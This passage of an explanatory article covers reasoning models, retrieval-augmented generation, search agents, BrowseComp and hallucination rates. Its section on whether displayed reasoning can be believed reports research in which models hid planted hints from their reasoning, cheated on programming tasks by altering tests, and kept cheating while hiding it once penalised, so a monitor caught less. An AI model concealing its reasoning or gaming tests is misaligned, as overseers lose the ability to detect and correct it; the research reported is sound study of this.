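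These controls prevent unexpected waits, but users must again recognise which questions need reasoning, a task the router was meant to take over. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, a slider with five settings is unlikely to help, since most people had ignored the earlier model menu. The figures from before the router support this view. The Think button is a simpler choice than a list of model names, but the tenant with the lease still has to think of pressing it.

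### Why companies hide the reasoning

When OpenAI launched o1, developers paid for reasoning tokens that they couldn't read. ChatGPT users saw only a summary in more readable language.

Willison quotes several reasons OpenAI gave for hiding o1's raw reasoning. OpenAI had left the reasoning untrained so that it could be monitored, which meant it might contain things the company wouldn't want users to see. OpenAI also mentioned user experience and "competitive advantage". Willison took the latter to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their models on o1's reasoning.

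That fear was reasonable, since anyone who could collect o1's reasoning could have used it for distillation, as DeepSeek later did with R1's. OpenAI now acknowledges this motive. Its service removes saved reasoning from a conversation when a developer switches to a less capable model or another organisation's account, which the company calls one of its "safeguards against distillation".

Hiding the raw reasoning makes work harder for people who build products with these models. Willison called the policy "a big step backwards" because a developer could run a complicated prompt but not see how the model had handled it. The raw reasoning might show where the model misread an instruction. Without it, the developer has to guess from the answer.

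### DeepSeek shows its working

By contrast, DeepSeek's free chatbot displayed R1's reasoning as the model wrote it in January 2025, and users liked this more than the industry expected. Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story* cites the visible reasoning as one cause of the chatbot's success, after its price and the surprise that a Chinese company had made it.

Platformer compares reading R1's reasoning to having an assistant who, before starting a task, explains what they think you want and how they plan to do it. This helped users phrase their requests, which they had long learned to do by trial and error because a chatbot's empty text box gives few clues. For example, if R1's reasoning shows that it has taken "a light dinner" to mean low in calories when the user meant quick to cook, the user can correct the request without working out why the recipe is wrong.

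For this benefit, the reasoning only has to reveal the misunderstanding, even if it isn't a true record of how the model reached its answer. Visible reasoning also makes a long wait easier to bear, even if nobody reads it closely, because something is happening on the screen.

DeepSeek trained R1 partly to make its reasoning readable. Reasoning that reads like a careful person thinking aloud will probably persuade more people, whether or not it is more accurate.

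### What providers show now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all offer developers summaries. The table describes their services for developers, and Google's column covers Gemini 3 models:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort settings | None to max, depending on the model | Low to max, depending on the model | Minimal to high, depending on the model |
| Examples of models that always allow some reasoning | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
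| Reasoning shown by default | None | None on recent models | None |
| Reasoning shown on request | Summary | Summary | Summary |

Anthropic has become more restrictive about showing reasoning over time. With Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, developers automatically got a summary of the reasoning, with more detail in the first few lines, but with more recent models they have to request one. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the raw reasoning. Some recent models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

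A summary of a model's reasoning can be longer than the answer and still not help the user check it. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for the capital of France with reasoning effort set to low. The answer is six words long, but the summary is several sentences about how the model considered mentioning the city's charm and decided to keep the answer brief.

OpenAI's earlier models discarded their hidden reasoning after each turn of a conversation, but GPT-5.6 models keep it by default, so an assumption behind the first answer that the user never saw can affect the third. All three companies can return the reasoning in encrypted form, so that the developer's software can send it back with the next message without being able to read it.

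### Whether displayed reasoning can be believed

OpenAI argued for monitoring o1's reasoning, "assuming it is faithful and legible". Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Levy and colleagues showed that this isn't guaranteed, because notes can help a model without explaining anything to a reader.

Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. The hints ranged from harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, to more troubling, such as a message telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

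If a model chose C on the plain version and A on the version that hinted at A, the hint was probably the reason. For these cases, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned using the hint, and corrected for answers that would have changed by chance. Claude's mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. With the message about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

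The reasoning that left out the hints was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned them, so the models weren't omitting them to save space. The models also mentioned the hints less often on the harder set of questions, where a reader most needs help.

In another part of the study, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for following hints that pointed to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six test environments its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Someone reading that reasoning would usually have seen an argument for a wrong answer without learning that it came from a hint.

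These are poor results for anyone who hoped that a model's written reasoning would reveal what influenced its answer. But the hints were very easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is A" can choose A without writing any intermediate steps, so the hint can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning. It is harder for a model to carry out a 20-step plan without writing any of it down.

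METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this difference in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR used a similar design but made some clues complicated enough that the models had to work them out in writing. In those cases, the reasoning almost always showed the model using the clue, as one would expect if the written text carries the computation from one token to the next.

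OpenAI found that reasoning can be useful evidence even when it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to watch another for cheating on programming tasks, such as changing the tests so they would pass. Sometimes the model wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. In one comparison, a monitor that could read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the model's actions.

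The researchers then tried penalising the model for such thoughts. The model kept cheating but mentioned it less, so the monitor caught less of the cheating. This supports one of OpenAI's original reasons for hiding reasoning from users. A company that displays raw reasoning will be tempted to train it to look good, and that training can make the reasoning uninformative.

A later OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested in a wider range of situations how well a monitor could predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Reading the reasoning generally worked much better than reading only actions and final answers, and models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Anthropic's finding that reasoning tended to be longer when a model didn't disclose a hint measures something different, although the two results seem to conflict. Anthropic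 compared responses that happened to be long or short, and a difficult question might produce both a long response and a missing explanation. OpenAI also varied how much effort a model put in, and more effort gives a monitor more to read.

These experiments suggest that auditors can learn much more from incriminating reasoning than from reasoning that looks innocent, especially when the influence in question is as simple as a hint. If a model writes that it is going to alter a test, for example, an auditor has good reason to investigate. Most of these experiments used models from 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

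The researchers read the raw reasoning, but ordinary users normally see only a summary, which can leave out the one line that matters. The summary may still help them spot a misread question or an assumption they don't share, but it can't show that nothing else affected the answer.

Users can, however, apply the method behind Anthropic's experiment themselves. Suppose a user asks which of two drugs a regulator approved first and adds that they think it was the older company's. The model names that drug and explains why. The user can then ask again in a new conversation without the remark, preferably a few times because answers vary by chance. If the model now usually names the other drug, the remark probably influenced the first answer, even if the displayed reasoning never mentioned it.

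## How answers are grounded in retrieved sources

Asking a question twice, with and without a stray remark, can show that the remark changed the answer, but it can't show which answer is right. Finding out when a regulator approved a drug, for example, requires checking the regulator's records. Software can do this for the user by finding relevant documents and placing them in the model's context.

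### From documents to a cited answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the standard method its name, usually shortened to RAG. With the citations that products have since added, it has six steps:

1. Software cuts the documents into short passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words.
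2. A neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages about similar things get similar lists.
3. When a question arrives, a second network turns it into a vector too, and the software ranks the passages by how well their vectors match it.
4. The software places the best few passages in the model's context, next to the question.
5. The model writes an answer.
6. The model marks which passage each statement came from, and the software turns the marks into links.

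The match between a question and a passage is the inner product of their vectors: multiply the first numbers together, then the second numbers, and so on, and add up the results. If x is the question, z a passage, and q(x) and d(z) their vectors, the weight that the system gives each passage is:

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

The probability of an answer y is then a sum over the best-ranked passages:

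p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Each term is the probability of retrieving a passage multiplied by the probability that the model gives this answer after reading it.

Suppose a user asks when the American regulator first approved a certain drug. The right answer is 2015, when the regulator approved it for asthma. In 2018 the regulator also approved it for eczema, and the company's press release about this is misleading here, because it is all about an approval but not the first one. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the question's vector is (2, 1), the three best passages might look like this:

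| Passage | Vector | Match | Weight | Chance of answering "2015" | Chance of answering "2018" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release, 2018 | (0.5, 1) | 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Regulator's record, 2015 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| News report, 2015 | (0.25, 0) | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

p("2015") = 0.55 × 0.10 + 0.33 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.70 ≈ 0.44

p("2018") = 0.55 × 0.85 + 0.33 × 0.02 + 0.12 × 0.05 ≈ 0.48

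The system answers 2018, although two of the three passages point to 2015.

Training can correct this without anyone labelling the passages as good or bad. Lewis and colleagues gave the system questions with known answers and adjusted it to make those answers more probable. In the example, training raises the match of the regulator's record, which has a third of the weight but supplies about two-thirds of the probability of "2015". It lowers the match of the press release, which has more than half the weight but supplies an eighth. The researchers trained the network that encodes the question and the model that writes the answer, but kept the passage vectors fixed because recomputing them takes a lot of computation. If training moved the question's vector from (2, 1) to (2, 0), the press release and the record would match the question equally well, and "2015" would lead by 55% to 35%.

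*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler arrangement, now typical, in which the software puts all the retrieved passages into the context together. The model can then compare them and may see that the two dates concern different diseases. Under the formula, the model can't make this comparison because it reads one passage at a time.

Retrieval helped a good deal even with the small models of 2020. Lewis and colleagues' RAG system, in which the part that wrote the answers had only 400 million parameters, gave the expected answer to 44.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. A model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval scored 34.5%.

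Their most telling experiment concerned 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 version of Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 version it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's Wikipedia, accuracy fell to 12% or less. Nobody retrained the model between runs. The main practical attraction of retrieval is that a company can update the information its product uses by changing the documents.

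Matching by meaning, using vectors, can work less well than an older method that counts shared words, which did better on a fact-checking test full of names. Vectors handle names poorly because the names of similar things, such as two drugs for the same disease, appear in very similar sentences. A user who asks about one drug doesn't want passages about the other.

### WebGPT and the search chatbots

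WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI research system, wrote one long answer to each question. OpenAI used Microsoft's Bing search engine to rank results and trained a model to search with it. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave versions of GPT-3 a text-only browser with a handful of commands for sending queries, clicking links, scrolling, finding words on a page and quoting passages. After each command, the software gave the model an updated summary of the question, the current page and the steps so far. When the model stopped browsing, it had to write its answer from the quotations it had collected.

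GPT-3 couldn't use these commands at first, so the researchers trained it on about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the same browser. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a reward model. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that the reward model scored highest. Evaluators preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit, where most of the questions came from, 69% of the time.

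Citations first helped the contractors who judged the answers. A contractor could check an answer against its quotations instead of researching the topic. This is quicker, but it tests only whether the quotations support the answer, not whether they are true. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, which was better than plain GPT-3 but worse than people.

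Search chatbots reached the public in December 2022, when the start-up Perplexity launched a search engine that answers in prose with numbered sources. Microsoft's new Bing followed in February 2023. In May 2024, Google began placing AI Overviews, which are short generated summaries, above its ordinary results for American users. OpenAI added search to ChatGPT that October. These products mostly searched first and wrote afterwards, which works well when the first results contain the answer.

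### Searching while reasoning

Before reasoning models, WebGPT could already search, read and search again. Reasoning models improved this loop because they can work out between searches what is still missing, and because they learn to search from the success of their own attempts instead of by copying people.

When OpenAI launched o3, it gave the example of a user who asks how California's energy use this summer will compare with last year's. OpenAI said the model could search for utility data, write a program to build a forecast, draw a graph and explain the main factors. With some invented setbacks, a run might go like this:

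1. The model plans. It needs last summer's consumption, a forecast for this summer, and reasons why they might differ.
2. It searches for last summer's figure and opens a page from a state agency, but the page gives only a total for the year.
3. It writes in its reasoning that a yearly total can't answer a question about summer, and searches for monthly data.
4. It finds the monthly data and a forecast. The forecast covers only part of the state, so it looks for last year's figures for the same area.
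5. It writes and runs a short program that compares the two summers and draws the graph.
6. It writes the answer, with links to the pages it used.

A system that searches only once would have had to answer from the page it found in step 2. It might have said it couldn't find the summer figures, or divided the yearly total by four.

OpenAI's deep research product runs the same kind of loop for much longer. o3 usually answered in under a minute, while deep research took 5 to 30 minutes and could draw on hundreds of sources. On its internal set of expert tasks, OpenAI found that the success rate rose as it allowed the model more tool calls, such as searches. Other companies built similar products, including Anthropic's Claude Research, which *SearchArt* (2026) describes as a series of searches that build on earlier findings and approach the question from several angles.

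By late 2026, users had more control over these runs. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the system first proposes a plan, which the user can edit. The user can also limit the search to chosen websites, add files, and interrupt the run to change its direction. The finished report lists its sources and the steps taken. The plan is probably the most useful addition. If the system has taken "energy" to mean only electricity and the user also meant gas, the user can correct it before the run starts instead of half an hour later.

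Long runs also need a way to manage context, because every page the model reads takes up some of it. *Harness-1* (2026) describes one research system that does this. The model can send up to five different queries at once, and software outside the model keeps a list of up to 30 useful documents, each graded for importance. A document can't get the top grade until the model has checked a claim against it. After every step, the software reports how full the model's context is. The model is instructed to start finishing when the context is 75% full, to stop searching at 90%, and to take no more than 40 turns.

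### How a model learns when to search

Companies disclose little about how they train models to search. OpenAI has said that it used reinforcement learning to teach o3 how and when to use tools, but little else. Jin and colleagues published a small-scale version of such training, which extends DeepSeek's method of rewarding correct final answers.

The template tells the model to reason whenever it gets new information, and to search if it lacks some knowledge. To search, the model writes a query between two markers. The software stops the model at the second marker, runs the query, pastes the top three passages into the text and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches the limit on the number of actions. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of whether the model searched or how well.

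This can teach a model to search. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a question. It searches in four and gets three right, then answers from memory in the other four and gets one right. The rewards have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so DeepSeek's formula gives each correct attempt an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantage averages +0.5 for attempts with a search and −0.5 for those without, so training makes searching more likely on questions like this one.

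If the model already knows the answer, attempts with and without a search both succeed, so training favours neither. The reward does not penalise unnecessary searches, and in Jin and colleagues' main experiment, the model searched more often as training went on. A company paying for the model to read the extra text would presumably want to add a penalty or a limit.

The training needs one more adjustment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every token in a successful response becomes more likely, but here much of the response is text from Wikipedia. If the model writes 200 tokens and reads 1,800, nine-tenths of the adjustment would go into making it better at reproducing passages it didn't write. Jin and colleagues therefore left the retrieved tokens out of the calculation:

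objective = ( Σ Iₜ × gainₜ ) / ( Σ Iₜ )

Here "gain" is the usual reinforcement learning quantity for token t, and I is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a token it retrieved. The average score on seven sets of questions was 43.1% with this change and 34.3% without it.

Three of the seven sets mostly contain questions that one fact can answer. The other four contain questions that need several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Averaging the scores within each group shows what searching and reasoning each contribute. All the figures are for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, as percentages:

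| Method | One fact | Several facts |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 22.7 | 14.6 |
| One search, then an answer | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| Trained to reason, no search | 34.6 | 22.4 |
| Trained to reason and search (Search-R1) | 52.5 | 36.1 |

A single search nearly doubled the score on questions about one fact, a larger gain than training the model to reason produced. It helped much less on questions that need several facts, because the model often has to find one fact before it can search for the next. To look up the birthplace of a film's director, for example, it must first find out who the director was. Search-R1 beat a single search by about eight points on single-fact questions and 16 points on questions that need several facts.

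The comparison slightly favors Search-R1, since the single-search system had no extra training on such questions. The smaller 3-billion-parameter model's relative gain over a single search was also only about half the larger model's, 20% against 41%. But the pattern across the two groups is what one would expect if the loop itself helped.

*ReSearch* (2025), published in the same month, also trained models to combine reasoning and search without examples of reasoning to imitate. Later work moved from Wikipedia to the web, where search results change from day to day, which makes training hard to repeat. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) trains its model on a stored copy of part of the web and tests it with live search. As its title suggests, it also tries to make use of questions on which every attempt earns the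 same reward, from which a model normally learns nothing.

### BrowseComp

In April 2025 OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025) explains that the question writers started with a fact and combined several of its characteristics into a question. For instance, a writer might pick an obscure novel and ask for a 1970s book by a former vet, set on an island and shortlisted for a prize that no longer exists. Checking one novel against this description takes minutes, but thousands of novels might fit part of it.

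The writers made sure that the answer didn't appear on the first page of results for any of five Google searches. People found the questions very hard too. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, human trainers attempted 1,255 of them and solved 29.2% within two hours. Of those solutions, 86.4% matched the official answer, so people got about a quarter of the questions right.

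OpenAI's results come close to testing reasoning and search separately and then together:

| System | Reasoning model | Browsing | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | No | Near zero | Memory alone |
| GPT-4o with browsing | No | Yes | Near zero | Search without trained reasoning |
| o1 | Yes | No | Nearly 10% | Reasoning about remembered facts |
| Deep research | Yes | Yes | 51.5% | Reasoning and search together |

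The combination scored about 50%, five times the roughly 10% expected if the two abilities simply added up. This makes sense because a model that can search but not plan will type in the whole description and find nothing. A model that can only reason may work out what kind of novel to look for, but it can't find the right one unless it already remembers it.

The table exaggerates the contrast, though. The question writers had discarded anything GPT-4o could answer, with or without browsing, so it was almost bound to score near zero. They had also discarded questions that o1 or an early version of deep research could answer, which makes those two scores more impressive. Besides having web access, deep research ran on a version of the stronger o3, had special training in browsing, and could use much more computation than o1. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*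 (2025), OpenAI's reported scores for deep research ranged from about 10% with little test-time compute to 51.5% with a lot.

OpenAI's comparison also has no result for o1 with browsing. The closest substitute is *BrowseMaster* (2025), which built a search system around DeepSeek-R1 and raised its score from near zero to above 30%. This is better evidence that search greatly helps a model that can already reason, although BrowseMaster also split the work between two agents and let them search by writing programs.

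A search loop achieved much less with a weaker model. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* tested an open system and an improved version of it, both running on GPT-4o mini, a small model without trained reasoning. On 60 BrowseComp questions, the original got none right and the improved version got six. The deep research products from Anthropic and Google also got none right at the time.

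BrowseComp's questions are deliberately unlike most of what people look up. When OpenAI released the benchmark, it said that models with fast browsing, such as GPT-4o, had already saturated SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A standard model with a search engine was therefore enough for ordinary facts. Jensen Huang's claim that o1's line of models grounded AI in research holds for questions that take many searches, but not for simple ones.

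Scores have since risen so far that the test hardly separates the best models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. With 1,266 questions, chance alone can move a score by about a percentage point, so these results don't reliably rank the top three.

A list of published results kept by Steel.dev, a company that makes browser software for AI agents, gives some idea of what is behind these numbers:

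- **More agents.** GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 90.4% to 92.2% when four agents worked in parallel. Claude Mythos 5 rose from 88.0% to 93.3% with several agents.
- **More reading.** Claude Opus 5 could use up to 10 million tokens on a question, with software condensing its context along the way.
- **Better housekeeping.** Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 69.0% when it condensed its earlier steps and 78.6% when it threw them all away at intervals.
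- **Smaller models.** AREX-2, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored 84.0%, far above what deep research managed in 2025.

Most of these scores come from the companies that made the models. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, ran its own test in August 2026. The highest score, 89.0%, came from Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search engine and up to 25 rounds of searching, close to the figure for Anthropic's own set-up.

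Part of the rise could also come from leaked answers, because a model that searches the web may find the test itself. Anthropic rechecked Claude Opus 4.6's results with a better detector and found three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. Counting them as wrong lowered its score from 83.97% to 83.73%. If other companies' checks are as good, leaks explain very little of the improvement.

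### Where each step can fail

Every step between the question and the link can go wrong, and the drug question has examples of most of them:

| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The model drops or misreads a condition | It looks for the first approval anywhere, not in the United States |
| Query | The query contains a mistaken assumption | A search for "2018 approval" finds only pages about 2018 |
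| Split | The cut separates a fact from what it refers to | One passage has the date and the next has the disease |
| Rank | A similar passage outranks the right one | The press release comes above the regulator's record |
| Read | The model misunderstands the page | It takes the date of the application for the date of approval |
| Stop | The model stops too soon or runs out of room | It accepts the first date it finds |
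| Write | The model adds something that no source contains | It supplies a reason for the delay |
| Cite | The link goes to a page that doesn't support the statement | The page mentions the drug but gives no date |

Even if every step works, the source may be wrong. When OpenAI launched deep research, it warned that the tool might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours and often failed to convey its uncertainty.

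Searching in a loop can let the model correct mistakes that it would miss with a single search. If the first page has the wrong date, a second page may contradict it. But a loop can also make an early mistake worse, because the model bases each new query on what it has already found. Once it has accepted 2018 as the date, it may search for details of the 2018 approval, find plenty, and treat them as confirmation.

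The last two steps are the hardest for a user to check. WebGPT's software recorded a quotation only if the words were on the page, so the model couldn't invent one, but it could still draw a conclusion that the quotation didn't support. Models also keep using what they learned in training. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer to a question from Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues' system still gave it 11.8% of the time. Answering from memory is useful when the memory is right. But if a product puts a link after such an answer, the user has to open the link and read the page to tell whether the answer came from it.

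## How reliable grounded answers are

Jensen Huang's phrase "trustworthy and grounded on truth" combines four separate properties: whether an answer is correct, whether it cites a source, whether the source supports it, and whether the system says "I don't know" when it has nothing reliable to offer.

Here are four possible replies about the drug that the American regulator first approved in 2015:

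| Reply | Correct | Cites a source | Source supports it | Admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2015", from memory, with no link | Yes | No | No | No |
| "2016", with a link to a news report that has the year wrong | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "2018", with a link to a page that gives no date | No | Yes | No | No |
| "I couldn't find the date" | No | No | No | Yes |

The second reply is a grounded answer in the usual sense, and it is false.

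People who audit citations mostly check support, since checking truth takes much longer. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that its citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they follow. Suppose a system writes five sentences:

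1. The regulator approved the first drug for asthma in 2015. (The link goes to the regulator's record, which gives this date.)
2. It approved the drug for eczema in 2018. (The link goes to a press release that confirms it.)
3. Patients inject the drug every two weeks. (There is no link.)
4. The company applied for approval in 2013. (The link goes to the regulator's record, which doesn't mention the application.)
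5. The regulator approved the second drug in 2017. (The link goes to that drug's record, which gives this date.)

Three of the five sentences have support, so recall is 60%. Three of the four links support their sentences, so precision is 75%. If the company deleted the link that doesn't support sentence 4, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%. Both measures check only whether the sources support the sentences, so neither would change if the press release were wrong about 2018.

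Before reasoning models were released, Liu and colleagues tested four search chatbots, including Bing's and Perplexity's. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The systems whose answers people found more useful tended to have worse citations, perhaps because copying a source closely makes an answer easier to support but less useful.

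### What reasoning does without sources

When OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it also published a system card, a document about the models' safety tests. One test was PersonQA, a set of questions about people whose answers are public. In the table, the first two columns are the figures that OpenAI gave. The other two follow from them if both are shares of all the questions, which is how they appear to work:

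| Model | Right | Wrong (OpenAI's hallucination rate) | Neither | Wrong, as a share of everything not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models know less. The result for o3 was more surprising, because out of every 100 questions it got 12 more right than o1 but also 17 more wrong. With a point added for each right answer and subtracted for each wrong one, o1 would score 31, o3 26 and o4-mini −12. OpenAI said o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones, but the company said it needed more research to find out why.

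On SimpleQA, o3 answered 49% of questions correctly and 51% incorrectly, so it almost never declined to answer. o1 answered 47% correctly and 44% incorrectly.

This comparison includes no model without reasoning, so it can't show that reasoning causes hallucination. But o3, the stronger reasoner, gave false answers about people twice as often as o1, so reasoning alone did not make AI trustworthy.

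### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation in two parts. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

The first part concerns a model's original training on text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so neither a person nor a model can work them out from general knowledge. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

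They also prove that writing correct statements is, in a sense, harder than recognising them. Imagine using the model to sort statements into valid and invalid, where half are valid and half are randomly chosen plausible errors. Then, approximately:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

If the model sorts 10% of the statements wrongly, it will make errors at least about 20% of the time when it writes. This approximation holds only when there are far more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, and the model's probabilities are about right on average. A related result is that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

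These results apply to a model that has only learned to imitate text. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, and the second part of the argument is about why this hasn't worked better. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 1% chance of being right will score higher on average if it guesses. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth might give a little. Companies want high scores on these tests, so they end up with models that guess.

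The remedy they propose is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the model's chance of being right, then:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should decline. At 95%, it is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5, so the model should answer.

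I find the incentive argument hard to dispute as arithmetic. But whether scoring is the main cause of hallucination is an empirical question, and the paper includes no experiment comparing models trained under different scoring.

 The arithmetic does at least apply to DeepSeek's reward for R1.

Reasoning removes some errors. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 across ten trials, while R1 spelled the word out and reliably counted one. Reasoning helps here because the letters are in the question, but a person's birthday can't be worked out that way. Search can find the birthday, but Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search fails.

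### How often the 2026 models guess

Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test does penalise guessing. It launched with 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, which models answer from memory. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining leaves the score unchanged. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 50% confident, the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' terms. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

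The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, and it is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 50%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had rates of 11% and 4%.

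GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all questions. A model with that rate that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly gives about 24 wrong answers and declines or partly answers the other 16.

For a few models, the published scores are enough to work out the approximate split:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
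|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones. Carbon had the best overall score because it often declined to answer. Someone checking a drug dose would probably prefer Carbon, while someone trying to remember the name of a film might prefer Fable and not mind a wrong guess.

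The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 20%. If an improved version correctly answers 30 of the 40 declined questions, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 50%.

Rates have varied widely between models. VentureBeat reported 51% for GPT-5.1 and 88% and 85% for two Google models. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 92%, and GPT-6 Astra cut this to 51% while gaining four points in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). In October 2026 the firm dropped questions that had become too easy, so the newest rates aren't strictly comparable with the older ones, but that change is unlikely to explain a fall from above 80% to 4%.

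GPT-5.6 Sol guessed far more than the earlier GPT-5.1, so guessing doesn't necessarily decline in newer models. It seems to depend a lot on how a company trains its model, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's gains to fewer hallucinations, but Google hasn't published enough about its training methods to show what changed.

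OpenAI's own numbers are much lower. Fortune compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra launch post and found that the model's reported hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol's changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Astra hallucinates less than Sol on both OpenAI's and Artificial Analysis' measures. Their rates for Astra, 2% and 51%, could both be right, since a rate depends on the questions, the tools and the denominator.

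### What search adds

Search makes models much more accurate on short factual questions, even without reasoning. GPT-4o scored about 38% on SimpleQA from memory. In March 2025 OpenAI reported 90% for a version of the model with web search.

OpenAI's launch material for GPT-5, from August 2025, allows a similar comparison for longer answers. One of its tests, FActScore, splits biographies into separate claims and checks each. The share of false claims fell from 23.5% without tools to 5.7% with browsing for o3, and from 2.8% to 1.0% for GPT-5 with reasoning. On a test that asks for explanations of concepts, o3's rate fell only from 5.2% to 4.5%. This makes sense, because a model is more likely to have learned a well-known concept than the details of an obscure person's life. The figures come from separate tables, so the set-ups may have differed somewhat.

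The most useful numbers for judging Huang's claim are in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025). OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT traffic, turned web search on, and measured the share of responses with at least one major factual error:

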